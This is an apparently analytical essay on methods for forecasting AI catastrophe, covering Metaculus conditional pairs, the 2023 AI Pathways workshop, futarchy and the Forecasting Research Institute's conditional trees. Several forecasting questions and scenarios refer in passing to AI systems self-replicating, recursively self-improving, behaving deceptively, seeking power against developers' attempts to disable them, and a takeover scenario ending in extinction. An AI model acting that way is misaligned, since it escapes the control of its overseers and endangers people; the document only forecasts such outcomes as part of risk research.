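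The results look unstable. Since the earlier count, 34 more people had traded on Manifold, bringing the total to 593. Over that time, the option that AI progress is gradual enough to allow safe experiments rose from 8% to 18%, and easier-than-expected alignment fell from 15% to 9%. Traders may have learned something, but a few determined ones could have produced the same change. A version with user-submitted answers did worse. Its two leading answers on Manifold were an advertisement for one user's "truth economy", at 15%, and "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz", at 14%.

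Forecasters on Metaculus don't tie up money, so they don't have that reason to prefer questions that resolve soon. The survey had neither scores nor prices, so its respondents gained nothing by being right or by misreporting their views.

### A cheap map of opinion

None of this matters much if the aim is to learn what people think rather than who is right. Cause questions are an efficient way to do that. The survey needed only six numbers from each respondent to reveal divisions that the similar medians conceal. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70% or more. The average distance from the mean was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario, which is well short of total disagreement. If the researchers had split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different answer, it would have been about 28. They also had little confidence in their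 answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Clarke and colleagues concluded that researchers had written far more about the single hostile superintelligence than about the other scenarios, even though respondents thought it no more likely than the rest. They could not have found this mismatch by asking only for the probability of catastrophe.

Repeating the questions can show how the expected route changes. Between June 2022 and September 2023, Metaculus's Ragnarök estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 3.06% to 6.16%, while the estimate for biotechnology fell from 2.21% to 1.52%. Metaculus calculates each estimate by multiplying the overall chance of a catastrophe by the share due to that cause, so the ratio of the two doesn't depend on the overall chance. The ratio of AI to biotechnology rose from 1.4 to 4.1, which means forecasters had come to see AI as a much more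 likely cause relative to biotechnology.

Overlapping options do less harm when a reader groups them. In *Manifold if okay AGI why*, one commenter grouped Yudkowsky's stories by what they had in common. Leaving aside the catch-all option, the commenter found 74% of the probability on stories that rely mostly on luck rather than on anyone's competence. A trader who couldn't choose between "a simple method just works" and "alignment is easier than expected" would have added probability to that group either way.

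## Conditional pairs and the 2023 AI Pathways workshop

In a conditional pair, forecasters estimate how much a nearer-term event would change the chance of an outcome, whereas in a cause question they work back from the outcome to what led to it. A pair about the government takeover would distinguish forecasters A and B despite their matching 40% forecasts, because A would think general AI more likely with a takeover than without one, and B would think it less likely.

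Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) gives the same reason for the format. Two forecasters can agree on the market share of Microsoft's search engine Bing and the future value of Google's owner Alphabet, but disagree sharply about how one affects the other.

### How a pair is built and scored

To create a pair, a user chooses two existing yes-or-no Metaculus questions, a parent for the condition and a child for the outcome. In the launch example, the parent was whether Bing would have at least 5% of the search market by March 2024, and the child was whether Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters gave the fall a 56% chance if Bing reached 5% and a 44% chance if it did not. Metaculus later let the child be a quantity, with a full range of values for each branch, but the parent must still be a yes-or-no question.

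When the parent resolves, Metaculus annuls the branch whose assumption proved false. It scores the other branch like an ordinary question once the child resolves. If Bing had missed 5% and Alphabet had still fallen below $1 trillion, someone who had answered 56% and 44% would have received a Baseline score of −18 for the 44% and no score for the 56%.

Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023) was a tournament made up entirely of these pairs. It ran from October 2023 to the end of 2024, with a new pair each week and about 60 in total. Three of them concerned AI:

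| Condition | Outcome | If yes | If no | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model passes a test of autonomous replication before 2025 | An AI company pauses a model because of a dangerous capability | 3%, annulled | 1%, resolved no | 28 |
| An AI wins a coding competition in 2024 | A frontier open-source AI exists | 20%, annulled | 20%, resolved yes | 18 |
| The US bans TikTok or forces its sale | The US and China agree an AI treaty | 1%, resolved no | 5%, annulled | 11 |

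The first pair is the most informative about a route. Autonomous replication means that a model can copy itself to new computers and keep itself running, and many safety plans assume that companies would stop if they found this ability. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a pause at 3% in that case and 1% otherwise. The child question, *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023), covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and resolved no for all three. This tested only the 1% forecast, so we don't know whether 3% was a good estimate of what the companies would do after a failed safety test.

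The coding pair on Metaculus has identical forecasts on both branches, so the forecasters thought the competition had no bearing on open-source AI. The outcome then surprised them, and anyone who had kept a 20% forecast on the branch whose condition was met would have scored −132. That score measures how well they judged open-source AI, but it doesn't test whether the competition was relevant.

In the TikTok pair on Metaculus, forecasters thought a treaty was less likely if the US acted against the app. A ban could have worsened relations or simply been a sign that they were already bad, and the two probabilities would look the same in either case.

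### What a 5% condition does to the scores

If a condition has a 5% chance of coming true, a forecast on its "if yes" branch has a 95% chance of never being scored. In a tournament of 60 such pairs, about three "if yes" forecasts would be scored, and there would be a 5% chance that none were. Collecting 20 scored "if yes" forecasts would take about 400 pairs, or nearly eight years at one pair a week.

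The scoring rule still rewards honesty, since a branch is annulled regardless of what the forecaster answered. But the reward for careful thought shrinks in proportion to the chance that the branch will count. On an ordinary question, someone who believes 80% and lazily answers 60% loses about 13 points on average. On a branch with a 5% chance of counting, the same forecaster loses less than one point. The incentive was even weaker for the autonomous replication pair, because forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an LLM pass an ARA evaluation before 2025* (2023) gave the condition only a 1% chance.

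Choosing conditions that are more likely to occur reduces this problem but does not remove it. Even when a condition has a 50% chance of occurring, only one branch of each pair resolves, so no score can directly test the difference between the two forecasts, which is what the pair was written to reveal. A platform could check these differences only on average, using many similar pairs in which some conditions came true and others did not, so sixty pairs on unrelated subjects would not work.

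### Four futures for 2030

In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop to find the policies most likely to reduce the risk from misaligned AI. It was the most ambitious early use of conditional questions about AI. About 20 people took part, some experts on AI or policy and the rest Metaculus' professional forecasters. Aldred (2023) reported the results that May in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop*.

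The organisers began by writing four scenarios for 2030, based on two uncertainties. The first was how fast takeoff would be and whether it would leave one dominant AI or many. The second was whether companies and countries would cooperate or compete.

- In "The Pause Perdures", no AI is much more capable than GPT-4, because society has chosen a limit and enforces it.
- In "Gatekeeper", an international organisation controls the only superintelligent system, and a global agency prevents anyone from building a rival.
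- In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", competing companies build many powerful AI systems, a few of which could be called general, and people hand over more and more decisions to them. By 2030 the human population is falling sharply, though few people know it.
- In "Crash on Takeoff", cautious developers build a general AI in 2026 and keep it under control, but another company secretly uses a less constrained system to speed up its own improvement. By 2030 humanity is extinct.

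The experts then named developments that would push the world toward each scenario, and ranked them. For the top twenty or so, the organisers and experts looked for US government policies or joint actions by AI companies that might affect them, and the organisers wrote forecasting questions about those. Small teams, each with technical and policy experts and at least one professional forecaster, answered the questions. On average, five or six people answered each one.

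This combination of methods was a few years old. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, argued that scenario planners imagine a wide range of futures but can't say how likely they are, while forecasters give good probabilities but only for narrow, short-range questions. They proposed writing the scenarios first and then asking forecasters about nearer events that would show which one was approaching. Foretell, a forecasting site run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used a similar method for technology policy, breaking large questions into measurable trends that a crowd could forecast. Others have since varied the method. Anderson-Samways and Delaney, in *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development*, asked six professional forecasters and five policy experts whether the US government will lead a project to build advanced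 AI, the question that divides A and B. In *Scenario Forecasting Workshop*, participants wrote their own scenarios and considered how their predicted date for superintelligence would change if they saw the first stages of someone else's scenario come true.

### What the workshop found

Most of the workshop's questions were of two kinds. Some asked how likely a policy was with and without a warning event, and others asked how likely a more final outcome was with and without a policy. These are the median answers from Metaculus:

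| Outcome | Condition | If it holds | If not |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents recursively improve themselves | API restrictions | 67% | 90% |
| AI agents recursively improve themselves | API restrictions and export controls | 60% | 90% |
| The US restricts computing power for AI training by 2025 | A moderate AI catastrophe happens first | 30% | 10% |
| More than ten leading AI developers in 2030 | The US restricts computing power | 68% | 51% |

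An API lets other software call an AI model. In spring 2023, programs such as Auto-GPT had begun to call language models repeatedly to pursue a goal, and the participants worried that these agents might rewrite and improve their own surrounding code. API restrictions would block the calls these agents depend on. Export controls would make it illegal for anyone in the US to open-source a model above a certain level. Participants gave API restrictions a 7% chance by 2027, and both policies together a 5% chance.

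Metaculus concluded that raising the chance of either policy could have a high impact, but its own numbers suggest a smaller effect from API restrictions alone. Of the 7% chance of API restrictions, 5 percentage points come with export controls and 2 without. The chance of self-improvement is 67% given API restrictions and 60% given both policies. Self-improvement therefore happens in 4.7 of the 7 points and 3.0 of the 5, which leaves 1.7 of the remaining 2. This implies about an 85% chance of self-improvement with API restrictions but no export controls, compared with 90% without API restrictions. If the chance of both policies were 4% rather than 5%, the 85% would fall to 76%, and medians from separate questions may not be consistent with each other. Still, the calculation shows how little the 23-point difference between 90% and 67% establishes when the condition is rare and half a dozen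 people supplied the numbers.

Metaculus printed the 51% and 68% in the last row of the table without labels. It also reported that participants expected restrictions on computing power to increase the number of leading developers, so the 68% must be the forecast with restrictions and the 51% the forecast without them. Participants reasoned that restrictions would stop the top companies from pulling ahead, leaving more competitors near the front. More competitors could intensify the race, but the team that studied this question thought slower AI progress under the restrictions would probably matter more.

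Participants gave a median of 4 and an upper quartile of 7 for the number of developers at the forefront when transformative AI arrives. That puts at most a quarter of the probability above 7, which is hard to reconcile with their view that more than ten was more likely than not in 2030, with or without restrictions. They may have expected the field to narrow before transformative AI arrived, or different teams may have disagreed. The definition may also have contributed, because developers counted as being at the forefront of transformative AI only if they had done a training run with at least a tenth of the computing power used to create it.

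The workshop also asked a cause question, about who will develop the first transformative AI. Participants gave a 70% chance to a for-profit company and spread most of the rest fairly evenly over a nonprofit, a government project and a nationalised company, which puts roughly 20% on the two state-run options.

The workshop did not produce a forecast of which scenario would occur. The only limit on any scenario's probability comes from a separate question, where participants gave a 2% chance that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity by 2030. "Crash on Takeoff" would count, so its probability can be at most 2%. Metaculus also did not publish the probability of each indicator under each scenario, which a reader would need to calculate a likelihood ratio. The scenarios helped participants think of questions, but the answers can't be used to tell which scenario is approaching.

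Some of the questions would also be hard to resolve. Metaculus published no definition of recursive self-improvement, the outcome behind its main conclusion, and people would disagree about whether a programmer asking an agent to tidy up the agent's own code counts. The definition of a moderate catastrophe is clear enough but sets a low bar. It requires a disaster that leads at least one senior official from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. Participants gave this an 80% chance by 2030.

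Two of the workshop's simpler forecasts, neither of them conditional, can be compared with later Metaculus questions. The workshop's forecasts included a 45% chance that open-source developers would match GPT-4 by 2027. Metaculus had resolved by January 2025 that a frontier open-source model existed, so open-source developers almost certainly matched GPT-4 about two years before that date. The forecasts also included a 50% chance that three of the largest AI companies would jointly commit to limit the development or deployment of AI capabilities before 2027. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) covered a similar commitment with a deadline one year earlier, and its forecast had fallen to 0.5% by late 2025.

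The workshop took twenty people two days, or about 40 days of work, not counting the organisers' preparation. Metaculus described the forecasts as having low to moderate resilience, meaning that more thought or information could easily change them. Later projects reused parts of the design, including conditional pairs made from indicators that experts named in interviews and, in 2025, questions about scenarios named Tool AI and d/acc.

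### A useless policy that looks dangerous

The participants repeatedly said that a warning event would make governments act. The scenario "The Pause Perdures" included a story in which terrorists use an AI to blackmail politicians and the resulting scandal leads to an international treaty. If the participants are right, conditional forecasts about policies can easily mislead.

Suppose a warning event has a 30% chance. Governments adopt a certain policy 80% of the time after a warning and 10% of the time otherwise. The risk of catastrophe is 20% after a warning and 5% otherwise, and the policy has no effect on it whatsoever. The four possible cases are:

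| Case | Probability | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, policy | 24% | 20% |
| Warning, no policy | 6% | 20% |
| No warning, policy | 7% | 5% |
| No warning, no policy | 63% | 5% |

Governments adopt the policy in 31% of futures, and most of those contain a warning. The risk where they adopt it is therefore

(0.24 × 20% + 0.07 × 5%) / 0.31 ≈ 17%

and the risk where they do not is

(0.06 × 20% + 0.63 × 5%) / 0.69 ≈ 6%

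A perfectly informed forecaster would have to answer 17% and 6%, and a minister who read the difference between those numbers as the effect of the policy would conclude that it nearly triples the risk. Even a policy that halved the risk in every case would appear harmful, at about 8% against 6%. For the pair to show any benefit, the policy would have to cut the risk by more than 60%.

The pair is correct. Someone who only wants to know which route the world is on should become more worried on learning that governments have adopted the policy, because adoption means a warning has probably occurred. The mistake is to read P(A | B), the probability of A given that B happens, as the probability of A if someone makes B happen, which statisticians write as P(A | do(B)). In the example, P(catastrophe | do(policy)) is 9.5%, the same as without the policy.

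Chaining the workshop's two kinds of question together can also give the wrong risk. A reader who knew only how a warning changes the chance of the policy, and how the policy changes the risk, might calculate the risk after a warning as 0.8 × 17% + 0.2 × 6%, or about 15%. The true figure is 20%, because the warning is itself evidence of danger.

For the API restrictions, the direction of any error is unclear. If Congress would pass them only after a frightening incident, 67% is too high an estimate for a world where someone simply imposed them, and the policy is better than it looks. If only an unusually capable government would pass them, that government's other measures might explain part of the drop from 90%. Participants may also have ignored these possibilities and answered the causal question directly, which is how Metaculus interpreted their answers.

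### Whether conditional markets can guide decisions

In 2025, the same problem became the subject of a wider debate about futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to make decisions using conditional prediction markets. Traders bet on an outcome, such as a company's share price, in two markets, one that counts only if the decision is taken and one that counts only if it is not. The decision-maker then chooses the option whose market has the better price.

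Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that this does not work, because the prices reflect what goes together with a decision rather than what it causes. Suppose traders think Tesla would do slightly better without Elon Musk, but have heard that the chair of its board may secretly want to ruin him. If the chair fires Musk, the rumour is probably true, and the chair may go on to damage the company. The share price would then be lower in the market that assumes a firing, even though the firing itself would help. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* traces this objection back to a toy example from 2015, and Hanson had already warned in 2013 that prices can mislead when decision-makers know things that traders don't.

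Letting the market make the decision would prevent anyone's hidden motives from influencing it, but prices can still favour the worse option. Dynomight shows this with two coins. Traders can buy a contract on either coin that pays $1 if it lands heads. The organisers will flip the coin whose contract has the higher price and refund everyone who bet on the other. Coin A is known to land heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader may sensibly pay more for B. If other traders discover that B always lands heads, they will push up its price and the contract will pay $1. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund.

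One commenter objected that this works only for traders whose bets do not decide the result. Anyone who pushes B's price above A's without knowing which kind of coin it is will cause the flip, after paying more than 60 cents for a contract worth 59. On this view, the prices of options that look unlikely to win are unreliable, but the winning option may still be the best one. Dynomight did not accept this and asked for a proof that markets reach the right answer. Hanson's defence was that prices will settle on the estimate that is most profitable to bet on, and that decision-makers should want that same estimate. This doesn't help the minister in the example above, because the most profitable prices there are 17% and 6%.

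Both sides accept that randomising some decisions would fix the problem in principle. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 20, the bets count and a coin flip determines the decision. Otherwise, everyone gets their money back and the decision-maker chooses freely. Warnings and private knowledge can't affect a coin flip, so in the policy example both prices would settle at 9.5%, correctly showing that the policy does nothing. *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* proposes randomising only 0.1% of the time.

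The drawback is again that each branch would usually be annulled. Its chance of counting is 2.5% with the die and 0.05% with the 0.1% version. Traders would then need rewards 1,000 times larger to justify the effort, so a $10,000 subsidy would have to become $10 million. An insurer could provide that for slightly more than $10,000, since it would almost never have to pay, or an organiser could run 1,000 markets and let only one count. Commenters replied that traders' money would still be tied up, and that such rare rewards might not deter someone who wanted to manipulate a price.

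A more basic limit is that only the person who makes a decision can randomise it. One commenter gave the example of wanting to know what would happen if Apple sued them, but Apple will not choose at random whether to sue. Most AI policy decisions have the same problem. A legislature is unlikely to decide at random whether to restrict computing power, and a question writer at Metaculus cannot make it do so.

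*Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) recommends replacing refunded bets with a single market on every combination of decision and outcome. One combination always occurs, so no bet is ever annulled. If Metaculus did the same and scored the combinations with its log score, forecasters would always receive a score, but it would test no more than a pair does. The probability of a policy and a catastrophe together is the probability of the policy times the probability of catastrophe given the policy, so the log score is the sum of two parts:

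ln P(policy and catastrophe) = ln P(policy) + ln P(catastrophe | policy)

If governments don't adopt the policy, the second part doesn't count toward the score. The combinations are also just as vulnerable to the warning event, since they contain the same 17% and 6%.

Question writers who can't randomise can ask about the warning explicitly. A forecaster who gave the risk for each of the four cases above would answer 20%, 20%, 5% and 5%, which would show that the policy makes no difference. This takes four numbers instead of two, and the case that matters most, a warning with no policy, has only a 6% chance of being scored. It also works only if the writer has thought of every important event that could affect both the policy and the risk. Two such events would make eight cases, and three would make sixteen.

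## Conditional trees built from expert interviews

A question writer working alone will miss events that affect both a policy and a risk, or that separate one route from another. People who have studied the subject for years may know of more. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) turned interviews with such people into forecasting questions about whether AI will cause human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project from May 2022 to October 2023.

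A conditional tree starts with today's forecast of a distant outcome, called the ultimate question. It splits at each indicator, an event that helps predict that outcome, according to whether the event happens. Each branch has a probability, and each tip has a new forecast of the ultimate question. In this study, the ultimate question, or U, was whether AI would reduce the world's population to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. An indicator can belong in the tree because it is a sign of danger, even if it doesn't cause that danger.

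### From an expert's idea to resolution criteria

The researchers interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Twenty-one were experts, most of them on AI risk, and three were superforecasters, generalists who had proven accurate on short-range questions. Each interviewee first gave a probability for U. The interviewer then asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewee picked the best one and gave the probability of U if it happened. The two repeated this for 2050 and 2070, so a typical interview traced one path toward catastrophe in three steps. Interviewees who expected powerful AI much sooner could choose earlier dates. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

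The interviewers noticed that people tended to suggest dramatic but improbable events. The interviewers also later regretted not asking how likely each chosen event was.

One expert described a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that alerts people to a larger danger. Many people would be "locked out of control of their own destiny" because an AI had put them on something like a blacklist. This would do them serious harm, and the authorities would respond with a clumsy workaround or security theatre. The question writers named this "administrative disempowerment". It resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems do any of the following in some country:

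- keep 1% of the population from a substantial part of their money for a year, or freeze domestic assets worth 0.5% of GDP for as long
- stop 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, if the country is a liberal democracy
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months
- cut more than 10% of the population off from the internet, or from legal parts of it, for three months
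- legally restrict where more than 5% of citizens can live or work for a year.

This is far easier to resolve than the expert's version, but it leaves out the serious harm and the poor response. The writers noted that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 over possible financial crime, more than one for every hundred residents. If AI made those decisions and the freezes lasted a year, ordinary fraud control could come close to meeting the criteria. The criteria also set no minimum size for the country, so in Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, a hundred frozen accounts could be enough. A government that used AI to persecute its opponents would also produce a yes, by a completely different route.

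The question writers drafted several versions of each question and looked for cases where each would wrongly resolve yes or no. But they also had to avoid events so unlikely that the answer would carry little information. The easiest way to make an event more likely is to drop a condition, which also gives forecasters less to read.

The interviews produced 75 questions, but the published list marks 15 of them as "not completed", three because they were too similar to others. Some of the other 12 were about pathways. One describes many independent labs building very intelligent systems without much capital, and another describes a world at the whim of authoritarian states or a few powerful corporations. Answers to these would help distinguish forecaster A, who expects a state project, from forecaster B, who expects a private company, but nobody wrote resolution criteria for them.

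### What an answer is worth

Careful forecasts on all 75 questions, at 20 minutes each, would have taken each rater 25 hours, so the researchers first had eight superforecasters screen the questions for about a minute each. The researchers then chose 13 questions for 20-minute forecasts, 11 from the interviews and two popular ones from Metaculus. They mostly picked questions that had scored well on value of information, but they also wanted some that might narrow the disagreement between the two groups (value of discrimination). In a later survey, the same superforecasters rated two more questions from the interviews and eight more from forecasting platforms.

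Value of information (VOI) is the amount by which a forecaster expects an answer to improve their forecast of U. Suppose an answer moves someone's probability of U from p to q. If q is now what they believe, then by reporting q instead of p they expect to improve their log score by

KL(q ‖ p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if q equals p and grows as they move apart. The forecaster doesn't yet know which answer will come, so each gain counts in proportion to its probability. With c for the indicator happening,

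VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c) ‖ P(U))

Raters had to supply only P(c) and P(U|c) for each question, because the law of total probability gives P(U|not c) once P(U) is known.

No question can be worth more than learning U itself. Someone who gives U a probability of p expects to gain this much from being told the answer:

Maximum = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The maximum possible value of information (VOI) is tiny for a person who is already almost certain, so McCaslin and colleagues report VOI as a percentage of that maximum. A question that scores 100% would settle whether AI causes extinction, and one that scores 0% would not change the forecast.

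An unusually high rating shows how the measure behaves. One superforecaster gave extinction a 0.1% chance and administrative disempowerment a 0.5% chance, but thought that disempowerment would raise the risk of extinction to 10%. If it doesn't happen, the risk must fall to

(0.001 − 0.005 × 0.10) / 0.995 ≈ 0.0005

or 0.05%. The divergence is 0.367 for a yes and 0.00015 for a no, so

VOI = 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015 ≈ 0.00198

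The maximum for this rater is 0.00791, and the question scores 25% of it. For a rater who also put the risk at 0.1%, but gave disempowerment an 18% chance and expected it to double the risk, the question would score only 1.2% of the maximum.

The 25% is easier to understand as a belief about routes. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, so the rater thought half of the 0.1% total risk came with administrative disempowerment. But about 92% of the question's value depends on it resolving yes, which the rater considered a 1-in-200 chance. By far the most likely result is that it resolves no and the rater's forecast drops from 0.1% to 0.05%.

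### Nine times better than popular questions

Eleven experts also rated questions, though not all of them. The two groups started far apart, with the superforecasters putting the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average and the experts at 16.8%. These are some of their average ratings:

| Question | Superforecasters: chance of yes | VOI, share of maximum | Experts: chance of yes | VOI, share of maximum |
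|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is poor (2050) | 6% | 6.3% | not asked | not asked |
| Administrative disempowerment (2030) | 16% | 3.6% | 37% | 1.3% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years (2030) | 33% | 1.7% | 17% | 0.6% |
| Developers try to disable a power-seeking AI (2050) | 38% | 1.6% | 54% | 3.0% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible (2030) | 39% | 1.4% | 25% | 0.2% |
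| A leading lab's AI behaves deceptively (2030) | 32% | 1.0% | 66% | 0.9% |
| No aligned general AI exists (2070) | 34% | 0.4% | 46% | 14.7% |
| AI equals graduate students in an exam (2040, from Metaculus) | 53% | 0.1% | 60% | 4.2% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, the superforecasters found the interview questions nine times as informative, on average, as popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold (p = .025, meaning a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in 40). For 2050 to 2070, the ratio was eleven, but this result could more easily be luck (p = .10). Two of the popular questions, whether a language model would beat a top grandmaster at chess and whether AI could make a full-length film, scored 0.00% for informativeness.

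Only eight people produced this result, and seven of them rated most of the popular questions. The person who valued the administrative disempowerment question at 25% supplied most of its 3.6% average. Without that answer, the average would fall to about 0.5%, below four other interview questions for 2030. The same person also raised the question's multiplier, the average factor by which a yes would raise the risk, from about 1 among the other seven to 13 for the whole group. One strong opinion also put the million-deaths question in first place.

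The interview questions' overall advantage is better supported than the ranking of individual questions. Leaving out the 25% would lower the average for the 2030 interview questions from 1.2% to about 0.8%, still about six times the average for the popular ones. But none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant, and after correction for multiple comparisons, every p-value among the superforecasters was 1. The table therefore doesn't give a policymaker good reason to choose the first question over the fifth.

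The ratings also changed a lot between the two rounds. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between a rater's one-minute and 20-minute answers was 0.03. All the superforecasters who answered gave the revenue question a value of zero in the screening round, but it ranked second in the later round. The rater behind the 25% had given disempowerment only 1.8% two months earlier. That rater's favourite then was the pathogen question, at 43%. It later dropped to 1.2%, although the researchers had finished writing its criteria in the meantime.

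The comparison also favored the interview questions. Most had passed a screening for informativeness, while the platform questions were chosen for their popularity, and people often forecast a question because it interests them rather than because it predicts something else. As a check, the researchers included two interview questions drawn at random from the bottom half of the screening. These averaged 0.14%, hardly more than the 0.12% for the ten popular questions. The study is therefore decent evidence that interviews followed by screening work better than choosing by popularity, but it offers little evidence on whether a typical expert's idea is better than a typical question on Metaculus.

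The ninefold figure also applies only to superforecasters. The experts rated only two popular questions, and they found one of them, about AI equalling graduate students in an exam, more informative than the power-seeking question from the interviews. They also found questions for 2050 and 2070 much more informative than those for 2030, at 5.9% of the maximum against 0.63% (p = .043). This difference illustrates the trade-off between rigour and relevance, because the questions the experts considered more informative will not resolve for decades.

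The interviews changed what the questions were about. Concrete harms from AI accounted for 20% of the topic labels in the interview set, compared with 7% on the platforms. One of the researchers compared 31 of the experts' ideas about alignment with existing questions and judged that 17 were mostly or entirely new.

### Four indicators and sixteen combinations

Ratings of separate questions can't be added up, because if one indicator almost guarantees another, the second answer adds little to the first. To build a tree, the researchers chose four indicators that the superforecasters had rated highly: administrative disempowerment, feasible pathogens, a million deaths with a poor response, and a power-seeking AI that its developers try to disable. Each can happen or not, which makes 16 combinations. Seven superforecasters estimated the probability of each combination and the risk of extinction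 if it occurred.

| What happens | Multiplier | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 0.3 | about 0.3% |
| Overall forecast | 1 | 0.94% |
| Feasible pathogens and AI deaths, whatever happens with the other two | 6.6 | 6.21% |
| All four | 10.7 | about 10% |

The raters gave a 2.82% chance that the pathogen and AI-deaths indicators would both occur. Multiplying this by the 6.21% risk if both occur gives 0.175%, so this unlikely combination accounts for almost a fifth of the total risk.

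A conditional tree comes closer to describing a route than any single question does. Someone who expects AI to kill people with a pathogen should put most of the risk on the tips of branches where such pathogens are feasible, and someone who expects an AI to seize power should put it on tips with power-seeking. Two people who agree that the total risk is 1% could therefore fill in the tree very differently. The published tree hides such differences because it averages the raters' estimates.

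The averaging can also distort the risk, because the researchers averaged the probability of each combination and the risk within it separately. In a hypothetical case, one rater gives a combination a 10% chance and a 1% risk, and another gives it a 1% chance and a 10% risk. Both think it contributes 0.1% to the total risk. But both averages are 5.5%, which multiply to about 0.3%, about three times what either rater believes.

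The overall forecast of 0.94% is much higher than the 0.25% in the earlier survey. In the seven or more months between the surveys, one rater rose from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, perhaps because of events, the exercise, or both. In a simple average of seven people, a forecast of 4.2% contributes 0.6 percentage points by itself, so the tree may reflect one person's view more than those of the other six combined.

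Each added indicator doubles the number of combinations, so n indicators produce 2ⁿ. A rater has to give each combination a probability and a risk, except that the last probability follows from the others because they must total 100%. That leaves 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 numbers to supply, which is 31 for four indicators, 63 for five and 2,047 for ten. With ten indicators, the average combination would have a probability of less than 0.1%, and few people can say whether such a future carries a 3% or a 6% risk. The researchers thought even sixteen combinations were too much work for the experts, so the experts' diagram in the study shows three separate questions side by side.

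### Impossible answers and tired experts

Conditional forecasts can contradict each other in ways that a single forecast cannot. Suppose a rater gives extinction a 1% chance, an indicator a 20% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if the indicator happens. The indicator and extinction then have a 2% chance of both happening, which is impossible if extinction has only a 1% chance in total. This is the conjunction fallacy, and the superforecasters often made the mistake at first despite their experience. The survey software checked whether

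P(U) > P(U|c) × P(c)

and asked for new answers if it was false. When the second attempt also failed, the researchers followed up themselves. They had to leave three of the experts' indicators out of one calculation because the interviewee's numbers could not all be true.

*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* recommends keeping inconsistent answers, on the grounds that an indicator must be informative if thinking about it changes someone's forecast of U. The forecaster gives P(U), P(U|c) and P(U|not c) separately, and the VOI formula uses all three unadjusted.

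But this can give a useless question a positive score. Suppose someone starts at 10%, thinks about an indicator, and decides that the risk is 13% whether or not it happens. The formula gives KL(0.13 ‖ 0.10), about 1.4% of the maximum and slightly more than the superforecasters' average for the pathogen question. Yet learning the answer wouldn't change this person's forecast. The thinking was valuable, and the question writer should record it by changing P(U) to 13%, which correctly reduces VOI to zero.

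Experts were willing to be interviewed but much less willing to rate questions. Those who did could choose a survey of three or six questions, so only four to six people rated each one. For the earlier screening round, the researchers had five colleagues and collaborators who knew the experts' views stand in for them. On the 2030 questions, the stand-ins' ratings had a strong negative correlation with the experts' own, and the experts ranked second a question drawn at random from the bottom half of the screening round. The questions that experts would find most informative may therefore be among those that nobody rated carefully.

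McCaslin and colleagues consider the full process too expensive for most subjects and recommend writing only one or two questions per interview. They also suggest that language models could do some of the writing and screening.

The resulting questions have attracted few other forecasters. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) is a public series containing the ultimate question, four of the indicators, and a conditional pair for each. By January 2025, five months after it opened, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* had 16 forecasters and a median of 7.9%. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, one of the platform questions in the researchers' collection, had 136 forecasters, though it had been open at least a year longer. Manifold's version of the disempowerment question had five traders in December 2025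 and stood at 34%. The power-seeking question also drew few people, with 12 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* and eight traders on Manifold's version. The two forecasts were close, at 70% and 66%.

One question's title also changed meaning when it moved to Metaculus. The superforecasters gave a 6% chance that AI would both kill over a million people and meet a poor response. The title of Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) assumes the deaths, and its 22 forecasters gave 69%. Using that number in the original tree would greatly overstate the danger.

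### When the route has no effect on VOI

The experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if administrative disempowerment occurred by 2030 than if it did not. Aldred, who reported on the AI Pathways workshop, commented on a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute that this was surprising. A warning is evidence that AI is dangerous, but it may also frighten governments into action. The institute replied that very few experts had answered, and that they might not expect this type of warning to provoke a useful response. In a related project with many of the same people, those most worried about AI expected deadlier warnings to lower the risk. Some forecasters in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also expected warning events to bring protective rules before a catastrophe could kill 10% of humanity.

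If the two effects were equal, P(U) would stay the same whether or not the warning came, and the question's VOI would be zero. The answer would still reveal a great deal about what kind of future was coming.

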